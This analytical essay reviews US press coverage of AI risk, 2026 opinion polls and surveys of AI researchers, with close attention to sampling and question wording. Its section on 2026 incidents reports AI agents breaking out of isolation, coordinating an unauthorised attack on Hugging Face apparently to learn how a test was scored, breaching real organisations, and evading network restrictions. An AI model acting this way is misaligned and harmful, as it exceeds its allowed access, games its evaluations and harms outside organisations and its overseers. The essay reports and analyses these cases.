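Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the more than 3 million articles the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three online workers to rate each one. The workers agreed 70 percent of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

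The share of AI articles that raised loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but the newspaper had mentioned the idea only 231 times in thirty years. One worker's vote was enough to count a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another worry, military uses of AI, they found that about a fifth of the paragraphs had been counted wrongly. Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar trend, so the fear was probably growing, though from a very low level.

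In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho sampled 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Three graduate students coded the articles, with an average agreement of 0.8 on a test set. Business was the main topic of about 35 percent of the articles. Slightly more articles discussed a benefit of AI (53 percent) than a risk (48 percent). The share that raised ethical questions rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018. The newspapers were fairly specific about risks such as job losses and invasions of privacy, but vague about threats to human existence. Most of the articles came from the New York Times, so the study covers a narrower range of newspapers than its title suggests.

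A smaller University of Delaware study, *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), examined three newspapers and a cable news network and also found mostly positive coverage, though runaway science was one of the two most common themes. Reporters evidently liked stories about technology escaping human control well before many of them treated the risk as a matter for Congress.

### After ChatGPT

The best measurement of the change in 2022 comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release by 18 popular free news sites, eight of them American. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, though their abstract calls the increase tenfold. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the collection predate ChatGPT. The true increase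 may be smaller, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages.

They also used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning with a speaker and a subject. The share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became three times as common. Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those written before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those written after. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. Reporters also covered the use of the new tools to cheat on school exams. Vague references to AI's "risks" or "dangers" also roughly doubled.

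ChatGPT may not be the only cause of this change. The study's second period ended on May 31, 2023, so it included the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction, published on May 30. All three produced sentences in which someone warns about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have shown what caused the change, and their design can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the people who warned about it.

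Coverage in the leading American newspapers seems more cautious than it was in the 2010s. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) finds a cautious tone in three prominent dailies, which wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) finds that the most common subjects in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal were effects on society and the economy. The studies measured tone or topic differently, so their results should not be combined into a single trend.

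Cautious coverage of AI may also reflect newspapers' general tone more than AI itself. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models summarise the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. The North American outlets were three American newspapers and Toronto's Globe and Mail. The share of articles with a moral about caution was 15 percentage points higher in these outlets than in those from China, India and the Middle East. Two thirds of that gap disappeared once Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally more negative tone of North American articles.

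The researchers estimated that 33.1 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the same newspapers' articles on other subjects. By these figures, the newspapers are less negative about AI than about other subjects, but the second figure is questionable. The published instructions ask the models how a story represents AI, which is an odd question about an article on something else. If the researchers used the same instructions for both groups, as they appear to have done, 40.8 percent isn't a reliable measure of how negative the other coverage was.

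### How much coverage goes to catastrophe

The share is small in every study that gives a number. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported a harm or risk from AI. The articles came from 27 countries, including the United States, and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count under several headings.

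| Harm or risk | Share of these articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | about 25% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Invasion of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

The denominator includes only articles that reported harm. Existential risk appeared in less than 3 percent of the nearly 43,000 articles the researchers first collected.

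These percentages are approximate. The two human coders agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97, but the language model that labelled the remaining articles had an average F1 of only 0.60 when compared with the coders' labels. It put about 15 percent of the test items in a plainly wrong category. "Existential risk" is also narrower than what people in this debate call catastrophic risk, because the study classifies help with biological weapons as unsafe content. Environmental harm would probably have a higher percentage today, since the articles predate the midterm campaigns over data centres.

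The same researchers used a different list of risks for the United States alone. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found social, economic or environmental harm in 37.3 percent of American articles that reported harms, malicious use in 31.1 percent and failures of AI safety in 20.0 percent. The last two figures are weak evidence that the press takes catastrophe seriously, because the study's examples are mostly about other things.

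Right-leaning outlets reported malicious use more often than other outlets did, in 43.1 percent of their articles. Much of this coverage was about the government or technology companies making AI "woke" or suppressing conservative opinion. Left-leaning outlets worried about AI that spread far-right propaganda, and only a handful of their articles mentioned terrorists and biological weapons. In the "safety" category, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning ones were more likely to write about human extinction and loss of control. The right-leaning coverage of these catastrophic risks fits the populist right's later interest in the subject.

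The older study by Chuan and colleagues gives a similar order of magnitude. Threats from AI were the main topic of 34 of its 399 articles, or 8.5 percent. None of these counts distinguishes a front-page investigation from a paragraph near the end of a business story, so they show how often the subject came up but indicate very little about how many readers noticed it.

### Who gets quoted

The press has cited people from business more than any other group. Chuan and colleagues found that 64.7 percent of articles cited someone from business, 29.1 percent a scientist, and 23.6 percent another kind of expert, such as an ethicist. Officials and politicians appeared less often, though more often from 2015 onward than before. The study had no category for advocacy groups, so it doesn't measure how often they appeared in the news.

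According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Brennen and others studied thirty years of American and British coverage and found that ten scholars received 70 percent of the press attention given to AI researchers. Only 6 percent of the experts in that study were women, and reporters favoured experts with industry jobs over those at universities. The reporters were also a small group. In another study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite, the journalist Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets. The habits and contacts of a few people can therefore shape much of what the public reads.

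The choice of source affects the tone of coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* found more positive coverage of AI tools when only their developers or vendors talked about them. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from earlier research that industry sources tend to lead the coverage.

The American debate has relied much more than Sweden's on people who build the technology. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of who wrote articles about AI in Sweden, found that academics in mathematics, economics and philosophy wrote most of the pieces on long-term risk. Computer scientists, politicians and people at non-governmental organisations wrote none of them.

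By 2026, some of the most alarming statements came from company executives and researchers, including Amodei and Coxon. A count of "industry sources" would group them with people promoting their companies' products, so anyone who repeats these studies on 2026 coverage will need to record what company people said as well as where they worked.

### The incidents of 2026

The year's best-known incident was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, it took place from July 11 to 13, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. A law requiring developers to report incidents quickly would have done little good before then, because OpenAI didn't know it had an incident to report.

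On August 26, 44 days after the attack ended, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports that gave a fuller account. METR, which tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, a more modest aim than most headlines about rogue AI suggest. That aim is also worrying, because many ordinary tests might give agents the same reason to misbehave.

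On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported this the next day and added that one of the models had released harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Judging by the timing, Anthropic may have reviewed its records after the news about Hugging Face. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in early September.

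OpenAI made further disclosures by September 25. According to the Associated Press, its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. On September 20, the Press Trust of India reported a separate case in which an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot.

| Incident | Date of event | Disclosure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16, by Hugging Face | 3 days from the end of the attack |
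| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | July 30, by Anthropic | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | By September 25, by OpenAI | Probably weeks |
| OpenAI agent gets around network restrictions | September 20 | By September 25, by OpenAI | 5 days at most |

The press usually covered incidents soon after companies announced them. Reports of Anthropic's breaches appeared within a day of the company's announcement, and reports of OpenAI's September case within about two days. Most of the delay came earlier, when a company had not yet noticed the problem or had not yet announced it. A list of known incidents therefore depends on what companies look for and choose to publish, and a developer with no known incidents may have safer models or may just disclose less.

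### Did the incidents move the debate?

The order of events only partly supports the idea that the incidents did in one summer what ten years of advocacy had failed to do. The employees' letter appeared eight days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and Amodei later cited the attack as a reason for slowing down. But work on the letter may well have begun before the attack, since gathering more than 1,100 signatures and settling the wording with OpenAI probably took longer than eight days. The executive order on advanced AI and the House draft on frontier models both date from June, so the July attack could not have caused them.

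Journalists' accounts differ in emphasis. An AFP report that The Straits Times ran in mid-September says that Coxon's resignation set off the alarm in Washington and that Amodei's essay followed. It mentions the Hugging Face attack as an earlier event. Coxon resigned 54 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a long gap if the attack alone caused the alarm. However, Congress was in recess until September 14, which may explain part of the delay. AP's look back in December mentions the unauthorised cyberattacks before the louder warnings but does not say that one caused the other.

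The content analyses can't show whether incidents or advocates drove press coverage. The largest ones end in autumn 2024, and the biggest jump they record followed the launch of ChatGPT. Google searches, which Ryazanov and colleagues also plotted, surged at the same time. The launch was neither an accident nor a campaign, so incidents and advocates can't be the only important causes.

A much better test would use daily counts for 2026 of articles on loss of control in a fixed set of outlets, Google searches on the subject, and mentions in the Congressional Record. Late July would be hard to interpret because the employees' letter and Anthropic's disclosure came two days apart. The week of August 26 is more useful, since it brought detailed reports about an incident and no comparable new appeal from advocates. The week of September 8 is close to the reverse, although Anthropic's fourth incident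 became public at about the same time. A jump in coverage in late August that lasted would suggest that the incidents mattered more, while flat coverage until Coxon resigned would suggest that the people giving the warnings did.

Coders would also need to record what prompted each article and what evidence it used. If a story about Coxon spends half its length on Hugging Face, both contributed to the coverage. Based on the dates and Amodei's explanation, my best guess is that this was the general pattern, with the incidents alarming people inside the companies, who then got the attention of the press and Congress.

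## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Several of the best-known pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast, and each time a majority said yes. The size of that majority and what its members want done vary a good deal with the question asked.

Pollsters also recruit respondents in different ways. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from a standing panel that Pew recruits at random. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that polls with the Associated Press, has a similar panel. Fox News interviews registered voters picked at random from a national voter file. YouGov, which polls for CBS News and many others, draws mainly on people who signed up to take surveys online, and weights their answers to make the sample resemble the country.

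For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50 percent, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or roughly 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people. Weighting widens the margin. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, it is 4.2 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 545. The margin covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. It excludes errors from badly worded questions or from samples that missed certain people, and in polls about AI these errors can be much larger than the margin.

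### Is AI moving too fast?

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, after the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast (AP, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times). Fox News (2026) and Pew had asked similar questions in the winter.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
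|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The Pew and AP-NORC results differ more than their headline figures do. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent said "too quickly".

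These figures don't show that the summer's incidents changed many minds about the speed of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll of May 9 to 11, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, 71 percent said "too fast," a higher share than AP-NORC found after the attack. But the questions differed (Fox asked about the use of AI, for instance), so the comparison could hide a real change of several points in either direction.

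CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked what people wanted done about AI. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for the survey from September 16 to 18, a few days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted AI stopped completely, and the common answer was to slow it down. Most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down unless China slows down too. Many of the people who signed letters about pacing hold both views, but they have proposed reconciling them through agreements that each side can verify.

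Poll results differ on how partisan the subject is. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. A YouGov survey that ended on June 1 found a gap of only 5 points, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans. Trump's dismissal of the warnings in September may have made Republicans less concerned in the meantime. But a CBS poll that same month found that views didn't closely follow party, so it is too early to say the issue has become partisan.

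Polls also disagree about whether concern about AI rises with age. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 sample, 41 percent of likely voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73 percent of those 65 and older. Pew asked a similar question that month and found almost no gap, with 55 percent of adults under 30 more concerned than excited and 59 percent of the oldest group. The discrepancy may arise because young people who are likely to vote differ from young people in general, and because Pew also offered the answer "equally concerned and excited".

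### From 72 percent to 64 percent

In August 2023 the newly founded AI Policy Institute announced that 72 percent of voters, surveyed in July, wanted to slow AI down. The 8-point gap between that figure and AP-NORC's 64 percent in 2026 is not evidence that support for caution has dropped, because the two polls differ in almost every respect.

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution | The Associated Press and NORC |
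| Sample | 1,001 voters, online through YouGov | 2,140 adults |
| Subject of the question | What should happen to AI development | How fast AI is developing now |
| Answers | Slow down 72%, speed up 8% | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The most important difference is that AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development, while the AI Policy Institute asked whether to change it. A person can think that AI is developing too fast and still oppose slowing it, perhaps because rivals abroad would carry on. Another may be content with the pace so far but want to slow down before the next step. The middle answer also matters. AP-NORC offered one for people content with the present pace, and 27 percent chose it. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports only two answers, slowing down and speeding up, and a fifth of voters chose neither.

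Journalists can easily confuse the belief that AI is developing too fast with the belief that it should be slowed. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, writes that 70 percent of people under 30 think the technology should be slowed, but the figure appears to come from AP-NORC's question about the speed of development.

Another survey from 2023 shows how large the effect can be. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it was too slow and 19 percent weren't sure. In the same year, 72 percent of another sample wanted to slow AI down. Pew's 63 percent in 2026 is more comparable with the 49 percent than AP-NORC's 64 percent is with the 72 percent, because Pew and AIMS both asked about speed and recorded people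 who were unsure. The 14-point difference only hints at a rise, since the samples and exact wording differ.

Poll results varied even more in 2023. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compares that year's polls. In a Public First poll that also offered the option of continuing at around the same pace, 33 percent chose slowing AI down and 39 percent chose the same pace. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, 82 percent chose to "go slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments. Support for slowing AI down can therefore appear to have risen or fallen since 2023, depending on which poll is the starting point.

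### What repeated questions show

The most reliable way to measure changes in opinion is for the same pollster to ask the same question again of the same kind of sample. Four pollsters have done this with questions closely related to the debate.

In December 2025 Fox News found that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a question Pew has asked since 2021. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked twice whether government does enough to regulate AI.

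| Pollster | Answer | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| Pew, in McClain and Park | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Government doesn't do enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |

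The 7-point rise in Fox's poll is probably real. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4 points. The rise among voters under 30 was 13 points, but that figure has a much wider margin because it comes from a small part of the sample.

In Pew's surveys, nearly all of the change in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT was released. The overall level has barely moved since then, but its distribution by age has changed. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup's surveys show a different pattern, with attitudes toward AI improving for two years and then worsening. Hostility rose 8 points from 2025, returning to about its 2023 level, so the trend a report describes depends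 on the year it starts from.

The trends suggest that Americans became much warier of AI in 2023 and that the balance between hope and concern has changed little since, though more people now call themselves very worried. The Fox, Pew and Quinnipiac polls all predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show how opinion changed in the summer of 2026.

### How questions produce majorities

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, especially on subjects they haven't thought about, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. Both can be true, so these answers don't prove acquiescence, but an advocate on either side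 could quote one figure and claim a majority. Not every statement won majority agreement, since only 39.7 percent thought that AI would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't.

The AI Policy Institute's highest figures in 2026 come from statements of this type. Between 82 and 86 percent agreed with three of them, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support for federal oversight was lower, between 59 and 78 percent, when the institute asked people to choose between policies or to say whether they supported or opposed one. The questions also covered different subjects, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to acquiescence. The lower range is the safer guide to support for actual policies, and every figure in it is still a majority.

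A forced choice avoids acquiescence by making people pick between two positions, but the result depends on the alternative offered. The institute's own survey illustrates this best. It asked voters about banning a local data centre, with the ban worded identically each time. Support for the ban was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre built under no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent when the alternative came with safeguards. A newspaper could honestly report either number as the share of voters who want to ban data centres.

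The same caution applies to the institute's main result, in which 78 percent chose mandatory safety standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. The standards in the question would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option placed all responsibility on the users of AI. Few supporters of lighter rules would describe their position that way. The institute's question about required or voluntary review is a fairer test, and 65 percent of voters chose required review while 22 percent chose voluntary.

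Wording doesn't always change the results much. In April 2023 YouGov divided people into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent in the group given no arguments, 61 percent in the group given an argument in favour, and 60 percent in the group given arguments on both sides.

Fox's December 2025 poll made voters choose between developing AI carefully, to manage risks to the country, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80 percent chose careful development and 20 percent chose rapid. Gallup asked about a similar trade-off in 2025, and its published summary of the question doesn't mention China. In that poll, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9 percent preferred speed and 11 percent were unsure. Mentioning China, the usual argument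 for going faster, may have moved some undecided people toward speed without reducing support for caution. That is a guess from two polls with different samples and answer options, and only a test that randomly varied the mention of China could confirm it.

Polls show that Americans are less preoccupied with the AI rivalry with China than Washington is. A little under half of AP-NORC's sample thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that most Americans believe China is already ahead, yet only 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Most of CBS's respondents, by contrast, thought that America had to move faster than China, but agreeing with that takes less conviction than rating the competition as a high priority.

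Questions about extinction are probably the least reliable of all. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 53 percent said somewhat or very likely. "Somewhat likely" could mean 10 percent to one person and 60 percent to another. AI Impacts found that 2023 polls asking for a number also varied widely, with a median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 of 1 percent in one survey and 15 percent in another. It argues that the public's true median estimate must be well below 15 percent, because people ranked several other dangers above AI. In three other surveys that year, between 6 and 22 percent of respondents said that AI was already smarter than humans, so some respondents had either misread the question or weren't taking it seriously.

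### Polls by advocates

The AI Policy Institute has been open about its purpose since its first press release, which said that the field needed an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that the institute would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and press them to act. The release is also careless in places, giving the share of voters who believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 percent near the top and 86 percent further down. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), the first press report of the survey, reported that the institute favoured caution. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* called the 72 percent "whopping" and described the institute only as a think tank.

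An advocacy group that hires YouGov gets the same sample as any other client, but it can influence a survey by choosing the questions, their order, which results to publicise and sometimes the timing. The Future of Life Institute commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that finished on October 5, 2025, the month in which the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Readers can best guard against a sponsor's influence by checking the full questionnaire, which the AI Policy Institute does publish, and comparing the results with those of pollsters that don't campaign. Pew, Gallup, Fox and AP-NORC all find majorities for caution, as the advocates do, but the advocates' more striking percentages are harder to find in other polls.

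### Agreement and salience

Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, so even an 80 percent majority may have no effect on how anyone votes. One way to measure an issue's salience is to ask people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. When Gallup did this in 2023, fewer than 1 percent named AI, according to AI Impacts. People who compared AI with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics ranked it below all three. In the release announcing its 72 percent finding, the AI Policy Institute acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political topics.

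Importance ratings are a poor measure of salience. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also said it about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents did not have to give up one goal to support another. Gallup's question about safety rules that slow development is better in this respect because it includes a drawback, though not one that respondents would have to bear themselves.

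In the Yahoo survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. People can find a product useful and still want rules for the company that makes it, as most drivers do with cars, but such wide use suggests that few feel the danger is urgent.

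AI has probably become a more important issue to the public since 2023. The NBC exit poll of November 2026 suggests this, but it combined AI and data centres in one question. A better test would be how many people now answer "AI" to the old open-ended question about the most important problem, and the reasons they give.

### Whom people trust

The public wants rules for AI, but most people don't trust one party more than the other to handle it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do a better job, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, 39 percent trusted neither and nearly one in five trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's own supporters trusted it more than the other. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's performance on AI.

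Fox News (2026) had asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, and 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. Only 3 percent gave any other response, so voters evidently had little encouragement to say "neither". In both polls, neither party has much of an advantage. But Fox's result makes the public look evenly divided between two trusted parties, while AP-NORC's shows that the largest group trusts neither.

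Confidence in government regulation of AI seems to depend partly on who is in the White House. Pew found that the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2026. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. The answers seem to reflect trust in the people now in charge more than views on whether regulation can work.

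Trust in companies is no higher. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, and in Pew's survey 59 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. Even so, when Fox asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28 percent, narrowly ahead of state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). Only 11 percent chose the president. Most voters want AI regulated, but none of these options came close to a majority.

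When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about preemption, only 16 percent chose to bar states from regulating AI, which the institute calls its weakest-performing proposal. Another 20 percent would let states make their own rules indefinitely. But half chose to let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and they might well accept the bargain in the House draft of June 2026, which offered federal rules in exchange for overriding many state laws.

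### What AI researchers expect

Researchers are harder to survey than the public because nobody has a complete list of them. AI Impacts, a research group close to the AI safety movement, has run four surveys of people who have published at leading AI conferences. About 21 percent of those it contacted responded in 2016, 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023.

AI Impacts collected responses for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the group emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of these after excluding people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at these conferences.

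In the best-known question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 answers in 2023. In the latest round, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers give very high estimates. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

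The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about 2 points. People asked for a probability like this tend to choose round numbers such as 5 or 10, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The question also combines extinction with a permanent loss of human power, and a researcher may consider the second much more likely than the first, so the median doesn't show that AI researchers think there is a 10 percent chance that everybody will die.

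Because 90 percent of invitations went unanswered, the result could be biased in either direction. Worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about the future. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk* shows how much self-selection can affect results. Its audience answered nearly the same question before the speakers began, and the median answer was about 50 percent.

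Forecasts of when AI will match people are just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. When the group asked about automating every occupation, the typical answer was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers have no settled view.

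In the 2023 round, 68 percent of the researchers surveyed thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. A researcher with the same views can therefore be counted as optimistic in one survey and worried in another.

Other surveys of experts are smaller or define disaster more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming the world carried on as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks. The examples of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a stock market can lose in a day, so these figures aren't comparable to estimates of extinction risk.

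Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, a year before Amodei's essays on the same subject. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. If the same difference holds across the profession, a survey that misses company researchers will understate researchers' overall concern about rapid self-improvement.

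The most recent figures come from the news site Cybernews, which surveyed 103 researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems, and that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop, combined. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so it isn't clear that a majority of all researchers want to slow or stop.

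### Where experts and the public differ

Pew asked the public and AI experts the same questions in 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It surveyed 5,410 U.S. adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States. It found the experts among authors and presenters at AI conferences. The expert results describe only the people who answered, because Pew had no way to weight them to represent a whole profession.

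| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Worry more that government will do too little to regulate AI than too much | 58% | 56% |

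The public and AI experts disagree most about the benefits of AI and its effect on jobs. Experts may know more about what AI can do, but they also have careers in it and are less likely than a truck driver to expect it to replace them. The public has probably not moved closer to the experts' view on jobs, because the share of adults who expected fewer jobs had grown to 71 percent by June 2026.

The public and the AI experts gave almost the same answer on regulation. This counts against the claim, sometimes made by supporters of lighter rules, that the demand for regulation comes from people who don't understand the technology. It also counts against the view that only fear of AI leads people to want rules, since most of the experts expected AI to benefit the country and still worried more about too little regulation than too much.

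## Experiments on what moves the public and lawmakers

A series of polls can show that opinion changed, but rarely why. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) finds that local officials' support for regulating AI rose between surveys in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, the pause letter and a surge of press coverage all came around that time, and the two surveys can't separate their effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the same audience before and after a Harvard talk, which narrows down the cause but can't show how a similar group would have answered without hearing the talk.

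Random assignment solves this problem. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different message (or none), and ask everyone the same questions. Because chance decided who saw what, the groups should be alike in age, party and everything else, apart from random differences. Any gap between their average answers larger than those differences would explain is the effect of the message. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data, allowing for those random differences. Researchers can also preregister an experiment by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that showed an effect.

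An experiment's result still applies only to the people, message and outcome that the researchers chose.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

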